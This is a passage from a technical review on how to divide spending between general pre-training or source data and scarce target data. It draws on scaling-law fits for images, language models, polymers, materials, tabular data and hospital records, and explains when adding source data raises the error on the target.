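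They looked for a formula with three properties. Unlimited real images should remove the error whatever the pre-training. Unlimited synthetic images should leave some error if the real images are limited. And without pre-training, the error should follow an ordinary power law in the number of real images. For $n$ synthetic and $s$ real images, they chose

$$L(n,s) = \delta\,(\gamma + n^{-\alpha})\,s^{-\beta}.$$

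Minami and colleagues later fitted this form to polymers, adding a constant for the error that neither kind of data removes. The effects of the two kinds of data multiply. Under this formula the best plan always includes some target data, whereas in Hanneke and Kpotufe's theory a buyer loses little by purchasing only the cheaper kind.

The effects multiply because fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network, so enough real images can correct whatever the network learned wrongly from synthetic ones. If the researchers had frozen part of the network after pre-training, that part's errors would have remained. In earlier theory for that case, the two errors add instead.

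Suppose a team needs 90% accuracy and has reached 70%. If the fitted error with unlimited synthetic images is 5%, rendering more of them will eventually be enough. If it is 15%, the team has to change the lighting or objects in its renderings, or pay for more real labels. Fitting the curve also takes computing time. The whole study took about 1,700 days of computing on a single graphics processor (GPU), including 1,300 for pre-training.

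### Barnett's law for language models

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, applied the same form to language. The study comes from Epoch AI, an institute that researches trends in AI. The law is

$$L(p,f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E.$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the target text, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), $p$ is the amount of pre-training, and $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data. More pre-training shrinks $A p^{-\alpha}$ but not the transfer gap $G$, so unlimited pre-training still leaves a loss of $G f^{-\beta} + E$. More fine-tuning data reduces both terms in the brackets through the factor $f^{-\beta}$. The last term, $E$, is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, and the rest of the loss is reducible.

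Barnett used Pythia, a family of models trained on a large text collection called the Pile. He took 15 saved copies of the 2.8-billion-parameter model from different stages of its pre-training and fine-tuned each on ten amounts of data from each of five datasets. Each of the 750 runs continued until the loss stopped improving.

The fictional encyclopedia contains biographies that a language model wrote about characters in a simulated world, so the facts could not have been in the Pile. The mathematics papers and the statistics textbook appeared after the Pile was compiled. The Pile does include the emails, which come from Enron. The last dataset is the genome of a house cat.

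| Dataset | $A$ | $G$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 284.8 | 2.570 | 0.730 | 0.123 | 0.538 |
| Mathematics papers | 318.0 | 0.166 | 0.756 | 0.059 | 1.758 |
| Statistics textbook | 177.3 | 1.305 | 0.627 | 0.126 | 1.367 |
| Enron emails | 181.5 | 0.595 | 0.611 | 0.159 | 1.373 |
| House cat genome | 43.6 | 0.548 | 0.718 | 0.228 | 2.677 |

The exponent $\alpha$ is similar across targets, so more pre-training reduces the pre-training term at about the same rate for each. The gap and $\beta$ vary much more.

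Barnett describes $p$ both as training steps and as tokens, but only steps fit the results. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens. With $p$ in steps, $A p^{-\alpha}$ for the encyclopedia falls from about 5.0 at the first saved copy (256 steps) to 0.05 at the last (143,000 steps). If $p$ counted tokens, the term would never exceed about 0.0001, so pre-training would have had no visible effect on the loss, which clearly fell. Barnett also describes $f$ both as tokens and as data points. His estimate of total compute fits tokens, with an average of about 13 passes over the data.

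### The best split

Let a step of pre-training cost $C_p$ and a token of target data $C_f$. The buyer wants the lowest loss for a budget $B = C_p\,p + C_f\,f$. At the best split, the last dollar spent on each purchase reduces the loss equally:

$$\frac{\alpha A\,p^{-\alpha-1} f^{-\beta}}{C_p} = \frac{\beta\,(A\,p^{-\alpha}+G)\,f^{-\beta-1}}{C_f}.$$

Rearranging gives the ratio of the two amounts of spending:

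$$\frac{C_f\,f}{C_p\,p} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\left(1 + \frac{G\,p^{\alpha}}{A}\right).$$

If the buyer has spent less than this on target data, the next dollar should go to target data. Otherwise, it should go to pre-training. For the encyclopedia at 143,000 steps, $G p^{\alpha}/A$ is about 52 and $\beta/\alpha$ is 0.168, so the ratio is about 9. For the mathematics papers, the ratio is about 0.4.

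The 143,000 steps take about $5 \times 10^{21}$ operations by the usual counting rule. At 2 dollars per GPU-hour and 300 trillion operations per second, that costs roughly 9,300 dollars. Encyclopedia data is then the better purchase until the buyer has spent about 84,000 dollars on it, and mathematics data until about 3,700 dollars. The 9,300-dollar figure applies even if the buyer downloads the model for free, because it reflects what additional steps would cost.

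The ratio rises as pre-training continues. For the encyclopedia, it passes 1 at about 5,600 steps, early in this model's training. For the mathematics papers, it would pass 1 only at about 575,000 steps, four times the length of the whole run. That estimate is uncertain because the 95% interval for the mathematics gap runs from 0 to 0.17. If the gap were 0, the ratio would stay at 0.08 no matter how long pre-training continued.

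The price of target data doesn't affect how many dollars the buyer should spend on it. If the price doubles, the buyer should spend the same amount and get half as much data, and the best number of pre-training steps stays the same. This follows from the power law in $f$, under which a given percentage increase in target data always removes the same share of the reducible loss. Barnett says the allocation moves towards pre-training when target data becomes relatively more expensive. Under the formula, this is true of the quantities bought but not of the dollars spent.

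The price matters more to a buyer who already has fixed amounts of general and target data. After 143,000 steps and with 1,100 target tokens of encyclopedia text, one more target token reduces the loss as much as about 1,170 more steps, or 2.4 billion tokens of general text, so it is the better purchase at any price below $76. For a buyer with 1.1 million target tokens, the break-even price is about 8 cents, assuming the same curve still applies.

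### A better purchase can still be expensive

Because $\beta$ is small, target data reduces the loss slowly even when pre-training has almost stopped helping. Halving the reducible loss takes $2^{1/\beta}$ times as much target data, which is about 280 times for the encyclopedia (about 100 to 1,400 times over the 95% interval for $\beta$). The next table gives this figure for every dataset at 143,000 steps, along with the increase in target data that would help as much as doubling the pre-training.

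| Dataset | Best target spending per dollar of pre-training | Target data equal to doubled pre-training | Target data to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| House cat genome | $20 | 1.03 times | 21 times |
| Fictional encyclopedia | $9 | 1.06 times | 280 times |
| Statistics textbook | $2.70 | 1.2 times | 245 times |
| Enron emails | $1.50 | 1.5 times | 78 times |
| Mathematics papers | $0.40 | 4.1 times | 130,000 times |

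For the encyclopedia, 6% more target data is as good as doubling the pre-training, and 17% more is as good as unlimited pre-training. A buyer with a large transfer gap should clearly choose target data, but may not be able to afford enough of it to reach a useful loss. If each target token needed a laboratory measurement, a 280-fold increase would usually be infeasible.

The cat genome shows why $G$ alone is a poor guide. Its gap is smaller than that of the Enron emails, although it looks nothing like the text in the Pile. Barnett attributes this to the genome's high irreducible loss and to how little structure it has for the model to learn. Text made of random digits would also have a small gap, because the model would quickly learn that nothing more was predictable. But the genome's pre-training term has shrunk to less than 0.01, so almost all of the remaining reducible loss lies in the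 gap. The genome therefore has the strongest case for target data of any of the datasets, with a ratio of 20, although comparing only the gaps would put it near the bottom.

### From simulated to measured materials

The same calculation works for the polymer densities that Minami and colleagues fitted. With their 71,068 simulations, the best split is about $1.90 on measurements for every $1 on simulations. But one simulation can supply dozens of properties, so a project that shares its simulations with others should count only its share of the simulation cost.

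Minami and colleagues also estimated that one experiment was worth about 109 quantum-chemical simulations for predicting miscibility, which is how readily a polymer mixes with a solvent. They trained a single network on simulated and measured values together, instead of pre-training and then fine-tuning. Adding either kind of data made the other more valuable. Barnett's and Mikami's formula implies the opposite, so Minami's group had to estimate the exchange rate directly from the slopes. A buyer who trains on both kinds of data together can't rely on the split derived above.

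Even when the fitted transfer gap is zero, more simulations may barely reduce the error. For the refractive index of polymers, Minami and colleagues fitted a gap of practically zero, which suggests that enough simulations could remove all the error, but the exponent was only 0.0145. At that exponent, doubling the simulations lowers the error by 1%, and halving the error would take about $6 \times 10^{20}$ times as many. Yoshida and colleagues, with a larger database, found exponents between about 0.011 and 0.438 for density, refractive index and glass transition temperature (where a polymer turns from glassy to rubbery). At an exponent of 0.438, five times as many simulations would halve the part of the error that simulations can remove.

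The gap is also hard to estimate. When Minami and colleagues fitted density against the number of simulations alone, the error approached zero. When they varied the number of measurements too, the fitted formula left an error of 0.0577 at the current number of measurements. Both curves describe the data within its range, but they disagree far beyond it. A buyer can therefore trust a predicted gain from doubling the data more than a predicted limit.

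An average curve may also combine materials that benefit from more source data with others that don't. Minami and colleagues pre-trained a network on the thermal conductivity of inorganic compounds and fine-tuned it to predict electrical conductivity. The two properties are closely related in metals, where electrons carry both the charge and most of the heat. More thermal data kept helping for the compounds that followed this relation best but made no difference for those that departed from it most. The average over all compounds levelled off at around 4,000 source compounds. That would have been a reason to stop collecting, even though more data on metals was still useful.

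In the miscibility data, predictions for chlorine-containing polymers and polystyrenes improved strongly with more simulations, while those for polyacrylamides hardly improved. But there were only 29 measurements for polyacrylamides, so that result may be due to chance.

The simulations don't have to be accurate to improve predictions. Yoshida and colleagues' simulations overestimate heat capacity because they leave out quantum effects, but adding more of them still improved predictions of measured heat capacity. Simulations of how tightly a polymer chain coils also improved predictions of the material's yield stress, which is hard to compute directly with such simulations. Yoshida and colleagues could check this only for polymers with existing measurements, which cover a small part of the possible chemistry.

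### Comparing data sources at several scales

A buyer may also have to choose between several data sources for the same target. In *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small trial picks the right one. They continued training a partly trained 7-billion-parameter language model for 2 to 75 billion tokens. In each run, 10% of the tokens came from the source under test and 90% from the model's usual mixture. They subtracted the score of an equally long run without the new source, so that longer training alone would not count as a benefit.

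For medical questions, they compared web pages filtered for quality with web pages rewritten by another language model. The rewritten text was better at small scales, but its benefit levelled off at larger scales and the filtered text overtook it, possibly because the rewritten text was less varied. Two kinds of synthetic mathematics problems showed a weaker reversal. In both cases, a single small trial would have led the buyer to scale up the wrong source.

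The crossing points are somewhat uncertain because Ostapenko and colleagues trained only one model for most settings and extrapolated parts of the curves. They say a wrong choice could waste hundreds of thousands of dollars, and they estimate that 100 billion synthetic tokens cost $500,000 to $1 million. However, the assumptions they list for this estimate give only about $26,000. A wrong choice may therefore waste less than they suggest, though actual costs would be higher if the processors ran well below the assumed speed.

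None of their sources needed a laboratory, but the same problem can affect a pilot experiment. The first 50 measurements may help a lot because they correct one simple bias, and the next 500 may add little. Fine-tuning on 10, 20 and all 50 of the measurements costs almost nothing extra and gives some idea of how quickly the benefit grows with more data.

### Predicting the target's curve from the source

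Even a small set of trials may be unaffordable when target data is very scarce. Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, try to predict the target's scaling law from one fitted to a source where data is plentiful. They treat the target inputs as a transformed version of the source inputs and define the information resolution, $\rho$, as the share of the information about the answer that survives the transformation. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training examples, their law is

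$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,\rho^{-\nu} + E + \kappa\,(1-\rho)^{\mu}.$$

If the transformation can be reversed, as when a sound is recorded as a list of frequencies instead of a wave, $\rho$ is 1 and the ordinary law applies with the same exponents. If the transformation destroys information, the model needs more data for the same precision, and the lowest loss it can reach rises by the last term. In their language experiments, $\nu$ was about 0.19, so losing half of the information raises the data term by only 14%. The higher minimum loss is the more serious problem, because no amount of data removes it.

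This could help a laboratory choose between many measurements with a coarse instrument and fewer with a precise one. The coarse instrument may be good enough for a rough model, but the laboratory needs the precise one if the required loss is lower than any amount of coarse data can achieve.

Han and colleagues tested the law by degrading text, images and speech, and report that they recovered the data exponents to within 3%. They also report that a law fitted to general text gave accurate forecasts for language models trained on health records. The method depends on the shift resembling a transformation of the source, and real shifts may not. It predicts how a model will improve when it trains on target data, but not how much of that data could be replaced with source data.

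### Limits of the fits and the effect of model size

Barnett's largest fine-tuning set had 1,100 tokens, perhaps two pages of text. The 280-fold increase for the encyclopedia would extend the curve to about 308,000 tokens, far beyond what he tested. The reducible loss is also uncertain, because a formula without $E$ predicted the loss just as well in his tests on held-out encyclopedia results. If $E$ is lower than the fitted value, halving the reducible loss lowers the model's loss by more than the table implies, but takes the same amount of data.

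$G$ may not be a reliable measure of how unfamiliar a target is. The emails were in the pre-training data, but their gap is more than three times that of the mathematics papers, which were not. Four of the five datasets are language, so it is unclear how well the values carry over to laboratory measurements or robot trials.

The law also predicts loss, which usually matters only as a sign of performance on some task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published results and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that pre-training loss fell steadily as chemical models and their datasets grew, but that it predicted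 performance poorly on some tasks.

The largest omission in the evidence is model size. Barnett wanted to vary it but could not afford enough runs. He speculates that larger models may have smaller transfer gaps, which would favour general scaling. For the encyclopedia, the transfer gap would have to shrink by about 90%, with everything else unchanged, before the best split at 143,000 steps fell to one dollar of target data per dollar of pre-training.

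Later findings are mixed. In *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) trained models on general web text, then switched them to more specialised text. They separated the effect of the switch from the improvement expected from continued training alone, and found that this effect was the same for models from 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters. That is evidence against larger models coping better with a shift, but the effect they measured differs from $G$. It describes how the loss changes while a model trains on plentiful target data, whereas $G$ describes what is left when target data is scarce and pre-training is unlimited.

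*Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) supports the more hopeful view that larger pre-trained models can reduce the need for target data. Its theory covers models adapted by training a smaller model, called an adapter, to correct them. If larger pre-trained models can use simpler adapters, they need fewer target examples, and in the paper's experiments larger models did work with simpler adapters. But the theory assumes that models already have this property and doesn't include a method for training one that does.

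A direct test would repeat Barnett's grid of runs at several model sizes. Fine-tuning on such small datasets takes little computing: all 750 of his runs used less than a millionth of what went into Llama 3 70B, a large language model from 2024. Pre-training models of different sizes and saving copies along the way takes far more, but the Pythia developers have already done this and released the copies. For a laboratory or robotics target, the test would also need enough measurements to fine-tune on several subsets and still hold some back to measure the error.

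## Controlled tests of adding more general data

A fitted scaling law predicts how another batch of source data will change the target error. In a controlled test, researchers add the batch, keep the rest of the training fixed, and measure the change. Early results supported general scaling, because models that were more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on unfamiliar data too. Later tests found some shifts where more source data doesn't change the target error, and some where it increases it.

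### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. They tested each model on held-out data from its training distribution and on data from a shifted one, then plotted one accuracy against the other. For most shifts, the points lay close to a straight line. One shift was from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, to newly gathered photographs in the same categories. There, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation between 1,060 models. For a shift to satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%.

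The line is clearest after both accuracies go through the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If $a_S$ is accuracy on the source and $a_T$ accuracy on the target, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_T) = k\,\Phi^{-1}(a_S) + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the shift but not on the model. With invented values of $k = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, models that score 90%, 95% and 99% on the source score 78%, 87% and 97% on the target.

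Training on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the data, moved models along the line relating source accuracy to target accuracy, but not away from it. Changing the size of the model or the length of training had the same effect. For shifts like these, a buyer can measure the benefit of more source data on cheap source examples and use the result to predict the benefit on the target.

Miller and colleagues also found shifts where this prediction fails. One was in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, where models had to detect tumours in samples from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. The spread remained after averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

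By 2025, some researchers were controlling for the link between in-distribution performance and performance under shift. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines whether a language model that performs well under one shift also performs well under others. It first subtracts the effect of in-distribution performance, because better models tend to score higher on all the shifted tests.

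### Diverse data in image-text models

CLIP, an image-text model from 2021, was well above the line. It learned from 400 million images and their captions, mostly gathered from the web. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the standard ImageNet photo test, most models trained on ImageNet lost 12 percentage points of accuracy, and CLIP lost 6. The usual measure of such an advantage is effective robustness,

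$$a_T - \beta(a_S),$$

where $\beta(a_S)$ is the target accuracy that the line predicts for a model with source accuracy $a_S$.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated what made CLIP robust. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained models on them with either the captions or ordinary category labels. The models trained with captions stayed close to the line for ImageNet models, so language alone had not made CLIP robust. Dataset size was not the cause either, since training on random subsets of the data only moves models along the line. The researchers concluded that the main cause was the diversity of the training images.

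A diverse collection might help because it teaches a model something general, or because it already contains images like those in the test. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues separated these explanations in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 images from a large web collection, trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions such as sketches and paintings, and used it to extract 57 million photographs. CLIP models trained only on those photographs did much worse on renditions. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the web collection, about 16 million images, and at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

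Much of CLIP's robustness therefore came from target data that its developers collected without trying to. This is a good argument for broad collection when the target is something people already post on the web. It has little bearing on targets such as assay results or robot trials, which a broader web search won't find.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) measured how much more diverse training data helps when the number of images stays about the same, in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* Their models had to identify sketches of certain objects by choosing from a fixed list of names. All the training sets were mostly photographs.

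| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Other styles, such as clip art and paintings | 30.1% |
| Other styles, plus sketches of some other objects on the list | 28.1% |
| Other styles, plus sketches of objects not on the list | 36.9% |
| Other styles, plus sketches of listed objects, including the tested ones | 44.3% |

Training on images in other styles, without any sketches, raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points. Sketches that included the tested objects raised it by a further 14.2 points, but sketches of only a few other listed objects lowered it slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected that because all of those sketches showed the same few objects, the models had learned that any sketch was probably one of them. Sketches of objects outside the list removed this clue and raised accuracy to 36.9%.

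A targeted experiment can fail in the same way if it collects data under the new conditions for only some of the possible answers. The blood-test startup made a similar mistake when it took all its healthy samples from students.

The kind of diversity matters too. Adding some styles barely improved accuracy or slightly reduced it. Even the most diverse training set failed on very simple doodles, apparently because doodles share too few visual features with the other styles.

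### Held-out elements and crystals

Materials databases allow a more drastic test, in which researchers remove every material containing a given chemical element from the training data. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024; published in Communications Materials in 2025), Li, Rubungo and colleagues did this with models that predict formation energy, using three databases of between 76,000 and 1 million entries. Other tasks left out a whole row or column of the periodic table, or all crystals with a given symmetry, bringing the total to over 700 tasks.

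The best model on ordinary test data was ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds. On the Materials Project database, its $R^2$ was above 0.95 in 85% of the leave-one-element-out tasks. ($R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.) XGBoost, a much simpler method that combines many decision trees, reached that score in 68%. These results are surprisingly good, since the training data contained no examples of how the missing element bonds with others.

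However, the $R^2$ threshold of 0.95 is fairly lenient, since it corresponds to a typical error of 22% of the spread in the energies. ALIGNN scored 0.996 on ordinary test data, which corresponds to a typical error of 6%. A task could therefore count as a success even if the shift had made the error about 3.5 times larger relative to the spread.

A small dataset was enough for this kind of generalisation. Li and colleagues made a dataset of about 1,200 crystals from six neighbouring metals, chromium to copper. With one metal left out, XGBoost scored between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.93 on ordinary test data. It generalised because its inputs describe each element by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so a missing metal resembles its neighbours. A language model that received each element as a separate symbol did worst in most of these tests, despite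 good accuracy on ordinary test data.

Li and colleagues therefore distinguish data that is new by label from data that lies outside the learned representation, the set of numbers into which a model converts each input before making a prediction. They projected these numbers onto a two-dimensional map and estimated how densely the training materials surrounded each test material. They counted test materials with almost no training materials nearby on the map as outside the training region.

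By this measure, 76% of magnesium compounds were inside the region even when the training data contained no magnesium. When the training data contained no oxygen, 87% of oxygen compounds were outside. The $R^2$ was near 0 for the oxygen compounds outside and above 0.9 for those inside. Of the materials with five or more elements, 92% were inside, so they were a less difficult test for models trained on simpler materials than they appeared. Other researchers had presented success on this test as an emergent ability of large models. The map is only a statistical guide, since some materials in dense areas still had large errors.

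More training data steadily reduced the error on materials with five or more elements, but the error on fluorine compounds rose as the training set grew from 100 to 100,000 materials. In the largest database, Li and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to 1 million materials, none of which contained hydrogen. The error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold, while the error on ordinary test data kept falling.

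The errors on hydrogen compounds were centred on zero with 1% of the training materials, but with all of them the predicted energies were mostly too high. A simple correction might fix part of this, because predictions for hydrogen compounds in the Materials Project still had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values, and those for oxygen compounds 0.9. But even the best straight-line correction could raise $R^2$ only to the square of the correlation, which is 0.49 for hydrogen and 0.81 for oxygen.

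Because all the energies in the study are computed, the relation between crystal and energy is almost the same for source and target, and the tests can't show how models perform when DFT and laboratory measurements disagree. It also made target data easy to obtain, since anyone who noticed the failure on hydrogen could have calculated energies for more hydrogen compounds with about as much computation as for any others.

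Models generalise less well on *BOOM*, a benchmark for small molecules, because it holds out extreme property values instead of elements. Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) trained 12 kinds of model on ten computed properties and tested them on the molecules with the rarest values. Even the best model's average error was three times as large on these molecules as on ordinary test molecules. This test is closer to a chemist's search for a molecule with a better property than any known one.

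It also produces a clear exception to accuracy on the line. For heat capacity, MolFormer, a model pre-trained on a large collection of molecules, had the lowest in-distribution error of all 12 models, but its error was 35 times larger on the extreme molecules. MACE, a graph network with less than a tenth as many parameters, had a slightly higher in-distribution error, but its error was only 1.7 times larger on the extreme molecules. Someone choosing between the two by in-distribution error would have picked MolFormer, whose error on the extreme molecules was 15 times that of MACE.

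### Tabular data up to ten million rows

Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) tested real shifts at larger scale in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*. They assembled eight prediction tasks with data in rows and columns, including delivery times, flight delays, weather and bank fraud. For seven of them, the target data came from a later period than the training data. They trained each method on 10,000 rows, then on 20,000, and so on up to around 10 million, keeping each task's test set the same.

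More data usually reduced the target error, but not by much. XGBoost's error in predicting how long a restaurant order takes to cook fell by 2.5% with 900 times more data. Its error in predicting delivery times fell by 3% with about 1,000 times more. Some of the remaining error is probably irreducible, so these percentages understate the share of avoidable error that the data removed.

Larger models helped even less. Rubachev and colleagues trained 95,700 simple neural networks, ranging from about 10,000 to 10 million parameters. Larger networks did better on in-distribution test data, and their advantage grew with the amount of training data. On the shifted data, about 100,000 parameters were enough for the best results on most tasks. For these tasks, a buyer who measured only in-distribution error would have paid for larger models that did no better on the shifted data.

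The two errors can also move in opposite directions. Researchers usually choose a network's training settings, such as the learning rate, and decide when to stop training by comparing errors on a validation set, which is data kept out of the training. Rubachev and colleagues compared validation data from the source with validation data closer to the target.

The choice of validation data made little difference at small training sizes but began to matter at around a million rows. For neural networks selected using source validation data, more training data could reduce source error while target error rose, most clearly for weather, flight delays and cooking times. With target-like validation data, target error generally kept falling or levelled off. LightGBM, another method based on decision trees, was less sensitive to the choice of validation data.

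A few target labels can thus be valuable even if the model never trains on them. To see how many are needed, the researchers made the shift stronger on three tasks. For example, they trained flight-delay models only on flights from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and tested them on flights from 2024. Neural networks selected with 5,000 target-like rows did about as well as those selected with 40,000. Even 5,000 is far beyond most laboratory budgets, and the experiment did not test fewer.

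They also tried the same target-like rows with TabPFN, a pre-trained model for tabular data that takes labelled examples as part of its input and predicts without further training. Adding the rows to its examples improved its predictions a lot when there was little source data. But its target error still rose as the researchers added more source data. The target-like rows had become a small share of the examples, and no separate step used them to reject a worse model.

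In the hydrogen experiment, Li and colleagues chose their settings on in-distribution data and trained ALIGNN for a fixed number of passes. In a related test with XGBoost, the error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds of training and then rose. Stopping earlier might have avoided part of the damage, but knowing when to stop would have required energies for a few fluorine compounds.

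### Pooling data from several hospitals

Hospitals with too few patient records of their own often add records from elsewhere. Shen and colleagues tested this practice with 12 American hospitals in a shared intensive-care database. The models used data from the first 24 hours to predict whether a patient would die. Each hospital contributed 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing. Models were scored by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

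Adding data from one other hospital raised the AUC in some cases and lowered it in others. Records from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. In one case, the AUC at hospital 73 rose by 0.06 when the model trained on hospital 199's patients instead of hospital 73's own. A likely reason is that only about 28 of hospital 73's 1,500 patients (1.9%) died, so its data contained few examples of the outcome the model had to predict.

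Shen and colleagues then looked for a simple way to choose. They trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and used its average score as a measure of distance. Results tended to be worse at greater distances, but the correlation was only −0.30. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not correlate significantly with the results. Including the outcomes in the distance measure made almost no difference, so a hospital could calculate the distance before anyone labels the new records.

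They used the score to choose three hospitals to add to hospital 199's data:

| Training data for hospital 199 | AUC |
|---|---|
| Its own patients only | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture of all the hospitals | 0.842 |
| Plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

These differences are small. At typical death rates, 400 test patients include only 20 to 40 deaths, so a single AUC is uncertain by about 0.04 to 0.06. Averaging over repeated splits reduced this uncertainty, but a change of 0.01 is still weak evidence. For hospital 443, a more flexible neural network improved slightly even when data from the three least similar hospitals was added.

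Average performance can also improve while accuracy falls for some patients. When data from the three most similar hospitals was added, accuracy for the worst-off demographic group at hospital 199 fell from 75% to 50%, although the AUC for all patients rose. At hospital 443, accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 58% to 83%. The groups were small, so both changes may be partly due to chance.

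### Why more source data can raise the target error

One cause is that models rely on features that predict the answer only in the source data. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) shows this with detectors for buses and trucks. When the researchers strengthened the link between vehicle type and colour in the training data from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2%. On a test set without the link, the detection score for trucks fell by 21%.

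More source data can strengthen this reliance. A model trained on 1,000 examples may miss a weak clue that would improve its source accuracy by half a point, but a model trained on a million can learn it. If the clue doesn't help on the target, the additional data has made the model worse there. More data from the same limited conditions doesn't help either. In one of Rubachev and colleagues' tests with a stronger shift, all the weather data for training came from late spring and the test data came from July, so more spring rows would not have added any examples of summer weather.

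Label noise can have a similar effect. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy labels and nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the answer, can together be enough to make source and target accuracy move in opposite directions. This could happen in a linear model that predicts $wx + uz$, where $x$ is a useful measurement and $z$ is a nuisance feature that stays near 0.01 in the source. If a label is wrong by 0.3, the model can fit it exactly by setting $u = 30$. If $z$ is 0.1 in the target, that weight adds an error of 3. With many nuisance features, each additional noisy example can add another such weight, while the estimate of $w$ improves and source accuracy rises.

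The third cause is a change in the composition of the training data. Suppose a laboratory has 100 target measurements of some quantity, each with a standard deviation of 1, and estimates the average. It then adds $m$ source measurements that are equally noisy but too high by 0.2. If it gives all the measurements equal weight, the expected squared error is

$$\left(\frac{m}{100+m}\right)^2 0.2^2 + \frac{1}{100+m}.$$

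The first term is the bias, which grows as source data makes up more of the average. The second is the noise, which shrinks. With no source data, the squared error is 0.0100. It falls to a minimum of 0.0094 at about 14 source measurements, returns to 0.0100 at 33, and reaches 0.034 at 1,000. In a small trial, the source data would therefore appear to help, even though buying 1,000 measurements would more than triple the error.

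If a laboratory knew the bias, it could subtract it or give the source data less weight. In a real model, the bias varies between inputs and nobody knows it in advance, although some target labels can help estimate it.

### Plotting target error against source size

All three causes show up in a plot of target error against the amount of source data. A buyer can usually make this plot before buying anything, by training on parts of the data already available:

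1. Divide the available target labels into one part for choosing settings and stopping points and another for measuring error.
2. Train on a sixteenth of the source data, then an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of it, with each subset containing the one before. Repeat each size with several random seeds, because models with the same source accuracy can differ widely on the target, as they did on Camelyon17.
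3. Plot source error and target error against the number of source examples, with a logarithmic scale for the number.
4. Make separate plots for target examples inside and outside the region that the training data covers, using a map like Li and colleagues'.

If training time is proportional to the amount of data, the four smaller runs together take less time than one full run. If source and target error are both still falling, more source data is worth buying at the right price. If target error has levelled off while source error keeps falling, the remaining error is probably a transfer gap, and further spending should go to target data. If target error is rising, the buyer should first try stopping training earlier or using a smaller part of the source data, which costs almost nothing. If the model does badly only on examples outside the covered region, a targeted experiment should measure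 those examples.

The number of target labels limits how small a change the plot can show. If two classifiers tested on the same $m$ target examples differ in correctness on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference between their error rates is about $\sqrt{0.1/m}$. A change should be at least twice this size for us to be reasonably sure of it. Detecting a change of 5 percentage points takes about 160 labels, and detecting 2 points takes about 1,000. With 50 labels, only changes of about 9 points or more are clear. A small set of target labels can expose a failure as large as the one on hydrogen, but it can't confirm the slow gains typical of general scaling.

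The plot also gives a rough forecast. Under a power law, each eightfold increase in data reduces the error by a fixed fraction of the previous reduction. In Rubachev and colleagues' results for XGBoost on cooking times, going from 10,000 to 80,000 rows reduced the target error by 0.0049, and going from 80,000 to 640,000 reduced it by 0.0041. The ratio is 0.84, so the next eightfold increase should have reduced the error by about 0.0034, but the actual reduction was 0.0025. The forecast was too optimistic, but it correctly put the gain at less than 1% of the remaining error of 0.48.

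A fast model can sometimes replace a slow one in these tests. On seven of the eight tabular tasks, a single exponent fitted the curves of all nine methods almost as well as separate exponents did. On the cooking data, the neural method TabPack took about an hour to select and train, compared with 56 hours for LightGBM. The replacement is only safe while the curves are falling, because simple neural networks and LightGBM behaved differently once source and target error began to diverge.

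Random subsets of old data can't predict the effect of a new kind of source, such as another hospital. To predict that effect, the buyer needs a sample of the new records and should add it in several steps, because target error may fall at first and then rise. Even with the same kind of source, error can start to rise beyond the largest amount tested, as it did for some of the tabular tasks at around a million rows. The buyer can limit the loss if this happens by buying enough to double the data, then measuring target error again before the next purchase.

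## Laboratory biology with cells, proteins and drug molecules

Biologists can download measurements of hundreds of millions of ordinary cells for free. But they usually want to predict what happens after an intervention, such as switching off a gene, altering a protein or adding a drug. Data on the effects of these interventions has to come from new experiments.

### What one data point takes

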